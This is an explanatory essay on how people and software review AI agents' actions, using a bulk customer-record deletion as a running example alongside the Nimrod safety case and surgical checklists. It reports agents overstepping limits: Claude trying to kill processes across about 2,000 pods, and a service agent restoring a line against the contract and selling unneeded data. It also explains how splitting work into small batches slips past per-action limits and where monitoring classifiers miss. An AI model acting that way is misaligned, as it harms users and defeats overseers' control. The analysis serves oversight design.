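The company could prepare a template statement for the deletion, such as "the query read {database} at {time}, and tax numbers agree in {number} of {number} pairs". Software would fill the gaps from the logs and hold the deletion if any gap stayed empty. Generating the record for another deletion would then take almost no extra work.

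The vehicle is an easier case, however, because it has a few settings whose effects engineers can model, whereas an agent can write almost any command. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the underlying system and its requirements are correct, and leave the argument for that to other methods. The equivalent assumption for the deletion is that the company has defined "duplicate" correctly, and D5 is a doubt about that definition.

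### Automatic checks and approvals that expire

Software that holds an action until the evidence arrives reduces the number of doubts a person has to consider. It can also save reviewers from rechecking old approvals. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that may approve insurance payments below $5,000 by itself. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their software records every fact behind the approval. If one of those facts changes, the approval expires and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. Unrelated changes don't affect the approval.

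In a replay of 42 scripted cases, the software found 15 approvals that later changes had made invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. Bhadane and colleagues compared it with a system that never rechecks anything, so the replay illustrates the design but doesn't show that it beats other ways of rechecking. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which an approval lapses if the context, rules, inputs or outputs change before the agent acts.

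This would suit D2, because a new order after the search would end the approval without anyone watching for it. But in a busy database, facts may change so often that approvals keep expiring and the reviewer has to consider the same deletion several times.

Bhadane and colleagues say their software can check whether evidence is present, where it came from and whether it agrees with other recorded facts. It can't decide whether a judgement based on that evidence is right, so it sends that question to a person. Automatic checks therefore remove many of the doubts that are quick to resolve and leave the slow ones, so the average time per remaining doubt may rise.

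### Sorting by reversibility and possible harm

The largest saving in the table comes from letting most actions through without human review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, eight of every 1,000 actions are irreversible, and a person could consider five doubts about each of those eight in a total of 3.3 hours.

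That 0.8% is a rough guide. Anthropic used its own model to classify which calls were irreversible, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo many changes. A company whose agents mostly email customers would have a higher share. Some reversible actions are also worth reviewing, since a change to a live system can do harm before anyone reverses it.

In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an engineer records in advance whether each kind of action is reversible, compensable or irreversible. The company can make up for the effects of a compensable action but not erase them. The agent cannot influence the label. A doubt that would only lead to monitoring for a reversible action can send an irreversible action to a person.

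A company can also make more actions safe to let through by isolating the agent's tools in a sandbox, so that mistakes can't reach anything important. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because people have to configure it for each new capability. And although the agent can rehearse the deletion in a sandbox, it has to change the real customer database to carry it out.

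Sorting means nobody considers doubts about the low-risk actions. If one in 500 of those 992 actions does some damage, the company will have about two incidents a day. That may be acceptable for scratch files, provided someone notices the damage and the actions really are reversible.

### Approving a plan or a batch

An approver could instead review the agent's plan once and let the agent carry it out. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may be reading plans more carefully, or plans may need more changes. A user can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so these figures don't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm.

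A plan also comes too early to settle some doubts. Before the agent runs the matching query, there is no list of records to check, so D1, D2 and D3 have to wait. But the approver could already ask for a test restore, and ask the staff who handled the import whether one customer may have two records. These are the two slowest checks, so starting them early would save time. Software could then check D1, D2 and D3 just before the deletion, and make sure the agent was still following the plan.

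A batch groups actions that are ready to run. The deletion is already a batch, since nobody would expect 40,000 separate approvals. Batching works here because the records share the same evidence, so a successful test restore covers all of them. It works less well when the actions differ. In the *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) experiments, a second model reviews all the tool calls an agent makes in one turn and either approves them all or replaces them with a single call or a reply to the user, so rejecting one bad call out of five also blocks the four good ones.

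The imported records also differ from the rest of the 40,000, so once the test restore succeeds, the approver could split the batch and hold only the imported ones.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

For actions that run without approval, the company could review a random sample later. Suppose 980 actions go through each day, 1% of them are mistakes, and a person examines 20. The chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. After ten days and 200 examined actions, it is about 87%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out that a class of actions is going wrong, but it will miss most individual mistakes. It also can't prevent mistakes, so it suits only actions that the company can undo.

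The sample has to be random to show how common mistakes are. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This finds bad cases efficiently, but it doesn't show how common they are across all sessions, and it misses any problem the safety systems didn't flag.

A company could also choose at random which actions get a full review beforehand. *Knowing When to Intervene* does this with half of the agent's turns. Comparing the two halves can show how much difference the reviews make, which a company that reviews everything can't measure.

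### When an action is in the wrong class

These savings all depend on classifying the action correctly. If the software treats the deletion as reversible because the backup log shows a success, the agent may go ahead without anyone opening the record of doubts or asking whether the backup works.

An action's name often doesn't show which class it belongs to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that even reading a file can disclose sensitive information to the model. Sending code to a shared repository may be routine if the repository is private but a serious leak if it is public, so Anthropic changed its classifier to check the destination.

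A small edit can also change what the agent is allowed to do next. *PegasusAI Studio* therefore requires confirmation for writes outside the user's project folders, because they might alter the agent's own permission settings. An approver who judged such an edit only by its size would probably allow it.

People also create classes that are far too broad. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can, for example, delete a database. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules, so these commands still go through its classifier.

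The classifier's mistakes affect safety and how long review takes. Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 actions need review. If the classifier misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, two risky actions run without review and about 38 actions go to a person, roughly half of them unnecessarily. With two doubts per action, the reviewer's time rises from 3.3 hours to 6.3. Making the classifier less cautious would shorten the review, but more risky actions would get through.

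One remedy is to treat the classification as a claim with its own doubt, "unless this action doesn't belong in this class". For the clean-up, software could confirm that the command deletes exactly the 40,000 listed records and changes nothing else. This would catch the badly written command that deletes every "inactive" customer. Actions that match no class should go to a person by default. Some actions that do match should also go to a person, because otherwise nobody would discover that a class is too broad.

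### When harmless actions add up

Even when every action is in the right class, a series of actions can do harm that none would do alone. Suppose the company lets agents delete up to 50 records without review because it can tolerate a loss that small. An agent could then delete the 40,000 records in 1,000 batches of 40. With the earlier invented figures for a permanent loss, the expected cost is $10 per batch, which looks trivial, but $10,000 in total. The agent might do this without intending to evade the rule, since programmers routinely split large jobs into small batches.

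The batches also share a backup. If the backup is useless, the company can't recover a wrongly deleted record from any batch. An approver who accepted D4 as a small residual risk 1,000 times would in fact have accepted one large risk.

Anthropic describes a similar case from its own work. Stopping one process is routine, but during a long session Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

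Limits on the total can catch harm of this kind. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits on what an agent can do, including caps on spending and on the rate of requests. The company could allow 50 unreviewed deletions per day instead of per command, and count deletions by all its agents together. Otherwise three agents working on the same database could make 150 unreviewed deletions a day.

A total doesn't help when the harm comes from the combination of steps rather than their number. In the example from Hossain and colleagues, copying invoice rows into a file and sending a file to the auditor were both permitted, but together they leaked the data. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examined 456 recorded runs of customer-service agents for a telecoms company. In one, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended but restored the line anyway,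 and the test scored the run as a success. In another, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, said so, and then sold them extra data that only someone who had run out would need.

Software can expose the unnecessary sale by comparing each action with what the agent learned earlier. But an action can pass such checks if the agent selects true facts in a misleading way. *Trust Is Not a Score* makes a related point about an agent preparing a medication order, whose tool calls may each be permissible even though the conditions for the whole task haven't been met.

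Someone therefore needs to consider doubts about the whole task as well as its steps, such as "unless these actions together do something we would have refused". This may take less time than it seems. If a day's 1,000 actions come from nine sessions and a person spends 20 minutes on each, the review takes three hours. It has to come before the first irreversible step, and the reviewer needs to see what the agent has already done as well as what it plans to do next.

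## How attention falls when people approve many actions

Sorting actions by risk leaves an approver with fewer to review, but this helps only if the approver still notices the wrong ones. Approvers become less likely to notice them as they approve more actions, because of habituation (a weaker response to a repeated signal) and automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions).

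Habituation and automation bias affect different entries in a record of doubts. Habituation leads people to dismiss doubts that are still open. Suppose an approver has seen "No" beside the test restore on forty deletions in a row, and every backup turned out to be fine. By the next deletion, the approver may barely notice the "No". Automation bias leads people to trust the software when it marks a doubt as removed. If the software has recorded that the query read the live database, few approvers will open the log to check.

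Fixing one problem can worsen the other. Frequent false alarms encourage habituation, but when software is nearly always right, people have good reason to stop checking it and then miss its rare mistakes.

### How false holds add up

Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions in a day, and two of them are faulty. Each action has a list of five doubts, and the software wrongly leaves each doubt open 2% of the time, independently of the others. It closes all five doubts for 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, of sound actions. It therefore holds about 9.6% of the 998 sound actions, which is about 96 false holds. The table shows how this changes with the length of the list and the error rate, assuming the software also holds both faulty actions.

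| Doubts per action | Chance of wrongly leaving each doubt open | False holds | Share of holds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 96 | 1 in 49 |
| 20 | 2% | 332 | 1 in 167 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 95 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 2 | 1 in 2 |

An approver who dismissed every hold without reading it would be right 98% of the time with a list of five doubts, and over 99% of the time with twenty. The fifteen extra doubts might catch a fault that the first five would miss, but they also more than triple the number of false holds, so a longer list can lead the approver to dismiss holds out of habit.

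Real errors may not be independent. If a logging failure leaves all of an action's doubts open at once, those errors together cause only one false hold. In the extreme case, where the errors always occur together, the software wrongly holds about 20 actions however many doubts are on the list.

The 9.6% is close to a figure from a real system. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 tool calls made by its employees, and the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks only the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. Rechecking flagged actions can spare the approver most of the false alarms, but it also lets some dangerous actions through.

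### How often people approve agents' requests

Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its more recent figure is 97%. Experienced users also turn the prompts off more often. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is over 40%.

Over the same range of experience, however, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This can work well for editing code, but it can't replace approval for a deletion that takes a second, which can finish before the user intervenes.

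Programmers report a similar change in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approve requests by default. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, so they may be saving their attention for requests that seem risky.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script did. Some reports had both problems. Because the study examined only reports of damage, it can't show how often approvals prevent it.

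### Experiments with faulty requests

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

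Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the commands it allowed, so adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The commands were obviously dangerous, and a classifier is better suited to catching such commands than to raising a doubt such as D5, about the imported records. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is what habituation would produce.

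People did better in two smaller experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, those using the conventional prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven.

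| Experiment | Approvers | Faulty requests as a share of all requests | Share of faulty requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One request per session | 14% |

People caught a much smaller share of faults where faults were rare, as they would be in real work. But the experiments also used different people, tasks and faults, so rarity may not be the reason. Some of Yan's participants may have been happy with the extra actions. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

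Automation bias probably partly explains why people missed defects in a coding agent's work in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 36 people wrote short programs with the agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they still missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

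### Browser warnings and hospital alerts

Web browsers provide far more data on how people respond to repeated warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure.

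Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings. WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers' two possible explanations, that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was annoying them with invalid ones. The click-through rate doesn't show which is right. Google later redesigned the warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who took it rose from 37% to 62%.

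Doctors face a similar stream of alerts from prescribing software, such as warnings about allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

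A company could keep the same figures for each doubt on its lists. If approvers dismiss D2, the doubt about live orders, 200 times and are right every time, the search for orders probably needs fixing. The problem is with the approvers if they dismiss D4, the doubt about the backup, 200 times and are wrong in 20 of those cases.

### What a high approval rate can show

If two actions in 1,000 are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all actions, while the rate for someone who approves everything without looking is 100%. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from careful review, careless review, or a mixture of the two.

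OpenAI's automated reviewer is a useful comparison because it doesn't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Its high approval rate mostly reflects how few of the requests were dangerous.

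A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, a slower kind of approval than a permission prompt. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller over the period, and the approval rate for code written by people fell.

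Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the number of comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. But reviewers who approve code have less to complain about, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if people read just as carefully. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and accept that it may have improved.

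People can also learn when to trust a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a habituation effect broadly, as the change that repeated exposure makes to a tool's effect on decisions. In simplified notation, it is

a₂y₂ − a₁y₁

where y₁ is the chance that someone yields to the tool without earlier exposure, y₂ is the chance after repeated exposure, and a₁ and a₂ are the average effects of yielding in each case. Suppose an approver yields 80% of the time both at first and later, but yielding improves accuracy by 5 percentage points at first and by 10 later, because the approver has learned which recommendations to trust. The effect is then 8 − 4, an improvement of 4 points. (These numbers are invented.) An approver who yields more often may likewise have become either lazier or better at judging the software.

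What separates the two is the share of faulty actions that the approver catches, and measuring it requires knowing which actions were faulty.

### Showing less, or showing it differently

One remedy is to show the approver only the residual doubts. For the deletion of the 40,000 records, the approver would see D4 and D5 but not the three doubts that the evidence has removed. This might help, because in the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long lists of an agent's steps. But summaries of those steps sometimes hid errors, and a list of residual doubts would likewise hide any doubt that the software had wrongly marked as removed. The approver should at least be able to open the rest of the record.

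Yan's experiment tested something similar with whole actions instead of doubts. For one group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and left ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. Removing the routine requests evidently didn't make people more discriminating.

Organising the information better looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues gave one group a full log of the agent's steps in order of time. Another group saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action, with the user's original restriction at the top and statements such as that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". People given the log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, while the other group approved 24.2% and was slightly faster. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9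 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement made no difference to how often people approved violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

Both groups did much better than the 55% with the conventional prompt, so most of the benefit came from showing the evidence at all. However, people approved fewer legitimate requests with the consequence display (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%). For the deletion, "Nobody has checked that we could get these 40,000 records back" would probably work better than "D4: open".

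Varying the display might slow habituation by making each request look less familiar. These experiments don't test this, because each participant saw only one design. Chrome's redesign shows that a better warning can change what people do, but Chrome improved the warning once rather than continually varying it. Moving the entries around could make an open doubt harder to find. Putting whatever is unusual about this deletion first would be a safer way to vary the display.

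### Predicting the answer first

An approver could also write down a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting advice. Hossain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* leaves testing them on agents' work to future research.

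A prediction guards against automation bias only if the approver has something to base it on. For the deletion, the approver would need to see the evidence without the labels "removed" and "open", and decide which doubts the evidence settles. That takes time, and on 998 of 1,000 actions it would change nothing. Asking for a prediction makes most sense for a few irreversible actions a day.

### Fewer requests per hour

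A company could cap the number of requests each person receives. The fall in Anthropic's experiment suggests this would help somewhat. But even if a cap had kept every tester as alert as testers were early in a session, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

In Yan's study, a third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action one by one. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when they received a request, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan also assigned some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the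 groups may have differed. Each session had at most 18 requests, too few to show whether a cap on requests helps someone who would otherwise face hundreds.

Under a cap, extra requests must wait or go to another person, because approving them automatically would defeat the cap's purpose. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI's advice is to "fix the boundary first", for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder it uses constantly, so that fewer requests arise. Correcting a faulty check also reduces the number by removing false holds, without asking more of the approver.

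### Inserting known faults

If faults are too rare to keep people alert, the company can plant some. On the earlier day with 98 holds, two of which had real faults, adding ten holds with planted faults would raise the faulty share from one in 49 to one in nine and would require ten extra reviews. The company can also use planted faults to measure the catch rate directly. If an approver catches 14 of 100 planted faults over ten days, the true catch rate is probably between about 7% and 21%.

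Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this some support. Each person did three tasks, learned how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the rise, because no comparison group did the second round without feedback.

The effect of seeing an agent fail may fade quickly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one where the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the results suggest that planting one fault a month would do little to keep people attentive.

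Approving a planted fault must never run anything. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that testers saw. Approvers should know that the company plants faults, but not when, and should learn promptly which ones they missed. The faults must also resemble real ones. If every planted fault is an obviously destructive command, approvers will learn to catch those and may still approve a deletion whose only warning sign is an untested backup.

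## When a safety record becomes paperwork

Approvers can ignore a record of doubts out of habit, but a company can also run its approvals so that even careful reading doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a manager has promised that the 40,000 customer records will be deleted by Friday. The approver reads that nobody has test-restored the backup (D4) but approves the deletion anyway, and would have approved it even if a test restore had failed. The record is then ritual paperwork, meaning that nothing it could plausibly have contained would have changed the decision.

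The word "plausibly" matters because almost anyone would stop on reading that the agent was about to delete the whole database. The test is about results that real checks might produce, such as a failed restore or 12 pairs of records with different tax numbers.

A safety record can influence its author's decisions as well as the approver's. If an engineer starts work on D5, notices that some imported customers have two contracts and takes them off the deletion list, working on the record has changed the deletion before the approver sees it. The approver could therefore say yes every time without the record being a mere ritual.

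### Records that rarely change a decision

When faulty deletions are rare, even a perfect record should change few decisions. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) discusses experts who rely on rules such as "a noise is just the wind". The rule is nearly always right, but an expert who follows it even in the rare case when it is wrong is no more useful than the rule. A record kept only as a ritual can therefore look the same for months as one that occasionally changes a decision, until a faulty deletion comes up.

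A record can also pass the test and still not be worth the time it takes to read. Suppose reading it takes five minutes and changes one decision in 2,000. That is about 167 hours of reading for each changed decision, which is worthwhile if the mistake would have cost $2 million but not if it would have cost $2,000.

Some records are useful after an action is approved. If an agent makes a bad deletion, investigators may want to know whether the approver had seen that D4 was open, and a court may want to know who accepted the risk. New approvers can learn from old cases. Graydon and Holloway note that safety cases also explain a design to the engineers who will modify it later. A company should judge these records by how well they serve those purposes, and software can often write them without making anyone wait. The danger is that the company will count a record it keeps for its lawyers as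 a safeguard.

### The Nimrod safety case

Britain adopted safety cases partly to stop people complying with rules without thinking. Graydon and Holloway describe a British committee in the 1970s which observed that detailed safety rules encouraged this, and that companies missed chances to reduce risk as a result. A safety case would make companies assess their own risks instead. Thirty years later, the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft became the best-known example of the same unthinking compliance.

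On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire were introduced between about 1969 and 1989.

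The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with a company called QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The fire hazard was on its list as H73, but nobody dealt with it:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both.
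- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open.
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully either, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes this sees a safety case as a record of what everyone already knows, and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a reason to inspect the aircraft. There had been warnings, including a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

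Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's base helped to write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. They were the people most likely to challenge the assumption. The safety case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

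QinetiQ's approval was a ritual in the strict sense, because it hadn't read the reports and so nothing in them could have changed its decision. The ministry's rating of H73 was a different failure, because someone considered the hazard and judged it badly. H73 is also easier to pick out in hindsight than it was in 2004, when it was one of many open hazards. But leaving so many hazards open makes it harder to notice the one that matters.

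Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, and he still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. In Britain, the military's guidance on safety cases, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, covers the same shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

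### Why useless safety work survives

The Nimrod's safety case reassured people without giving them good reason. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. The Certus expression for D4 could have this effect because it accepts a restore report without checking the result.

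Probative blindness differs from ritual. An approver might approve every deletion that comes with a report and hold the rest. The report would then decide the outcome, so it wouldn't be ritual, but the approver would still learn nothing from it about whether the backup works.

Rae and Alexander support the idea of probative blindness with historical examples and a discussion of their causes. These examples can show that it occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is, partly because people examine safety work most closely after an accident.

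Rae also helped introduce the term "safety clutter" with David Provan and other colleagues. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition of it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but don't make operational work safer. Clutter builds up mainly when people duplicate a safety activity, apply a rule far beyond the situation it was meant for, or specify a task in more detail than it needs.

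The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes how this happens on building sites. Companies found requirements easy to add, especially after an incident, and hard to remove. After a serious one, they often imposed a blanket requirement that also covered work without the relevant risk. A safety coordinator called one policy generic and outdated, and said it no longer matched what people did.

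Something similar could happen to the list of doubts about deletions. If an agent once destroyed imported contracts, the company might require a check for imported records before every deletion, even in databases that have never held any.

Hospital staff also complain about clutter. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed healthcare staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding" (visiting patients at set intervals) as low-value practices. However, staff can't easily see the accidents that a practice prevents, so some of these practices may be more useful than they seem. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't state an objective for their own tasks, which is harder to explain away.

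Those tasks may have a purpose other than preventing injuries. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that making work safer is only part of its purpose. One kind of safety work is "demonstrated safety", or proving safety to outsiders. The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* objects that the whole scheme leaves out what safety should be about, which is helping people deal with risk. Rae and Provan offer an argument and a model, and do not measure how much safety work is useless. Their account does suggest that a company might keep a record no approver uses because a customer or regulator may still ask for it.

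Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they increasingly check its systems of control instead. The organisation responds by producing procedures and documents that are easy to audit. A successful audit then reassures people, even if it provides little evidence of the quality of the work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

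Power's evidence is mainly the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, and his reading of how auditors work. It makes a good case that auditing can become a ritual, but doesn't measure how often that happens. Haddon-Cave recounts testimony that fits the argument well. A former railway inspector complained to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Auditors of an agent's approvals could do the same if they checked that every deletion had five completed entries but never tried to restore a backup.

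### Two studies of surgical checklists

Surgery provides the best-known evidence on whether completing a safety record improves results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The items include confirming the patient's identity and checking that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied what happened when hospitals across the province adopted checklists. Both studies compared patients treated before and after the hospitals began using checklists.

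| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Source of the results | Data collectors at each hospital | Administrative health records |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, but neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The plausible range for the odds of death in Ontario ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklists there may have helped a little, but an effect as large as the one in 2009 is very unlikely.

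In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the likely reason was that many teams weren't really using the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. But a team can tick every box without stopping to talk. The 2009 study had local leaders introduce the checklist and train staff, and it measured whether patients received six basic safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time, not just whether teams completed the form. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

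There are other explanations. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, which left less room for improvement, and the Ontario study compared only three months before the change with three months after it. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the lower-income hospitals. All eight hospitals in that study had agreed to take part, and staff may have worked more carefully because researchers were watching. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so other changes could have affected either result.

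We would expect Ontario's result if many teams treated the checklist as a ritual, but nobody observed enough operations there to confirm that they did. The reported completion rate can't show this, because it would be close to 100% either way. A company that recorded only how many deletions had a completed list of doubts would have the same problem.

### Whether doubts are harder to turn into a ritual

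Advocates of eliminative argumentation think it makes safety cases less likely to become a ritual. Diemert and colleagues use the Nimrod aircraft to show how confirmation bias can undermine a safety case. They argue that conventional diagrams of claims and evidence neither encourage people to express doubts nor give them a way to show residual risk.

Haddon-Cave's criticisms give them some support. He complained that military safety cases argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. Asking for doubts makes engineers do that examination, and QNX's engineers found new problems when they tried it. But that was in 2018, the first time they had recorded doubts this way, when the exercise was least likely to have become routine.

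The Nimrod is also evidence against the advocates. H73 was on the list and marked "Open", much as D4 is, but recording it made no difference because an open hazard didn't stop the aircraft from flying. Software that holds an action until someone settles the doubt would fix that, but it would also give people under pressure a reason to settle doubts badly. The ministry's team could have released such a hold by classing H73 as "Tolerable", which it did anyway.

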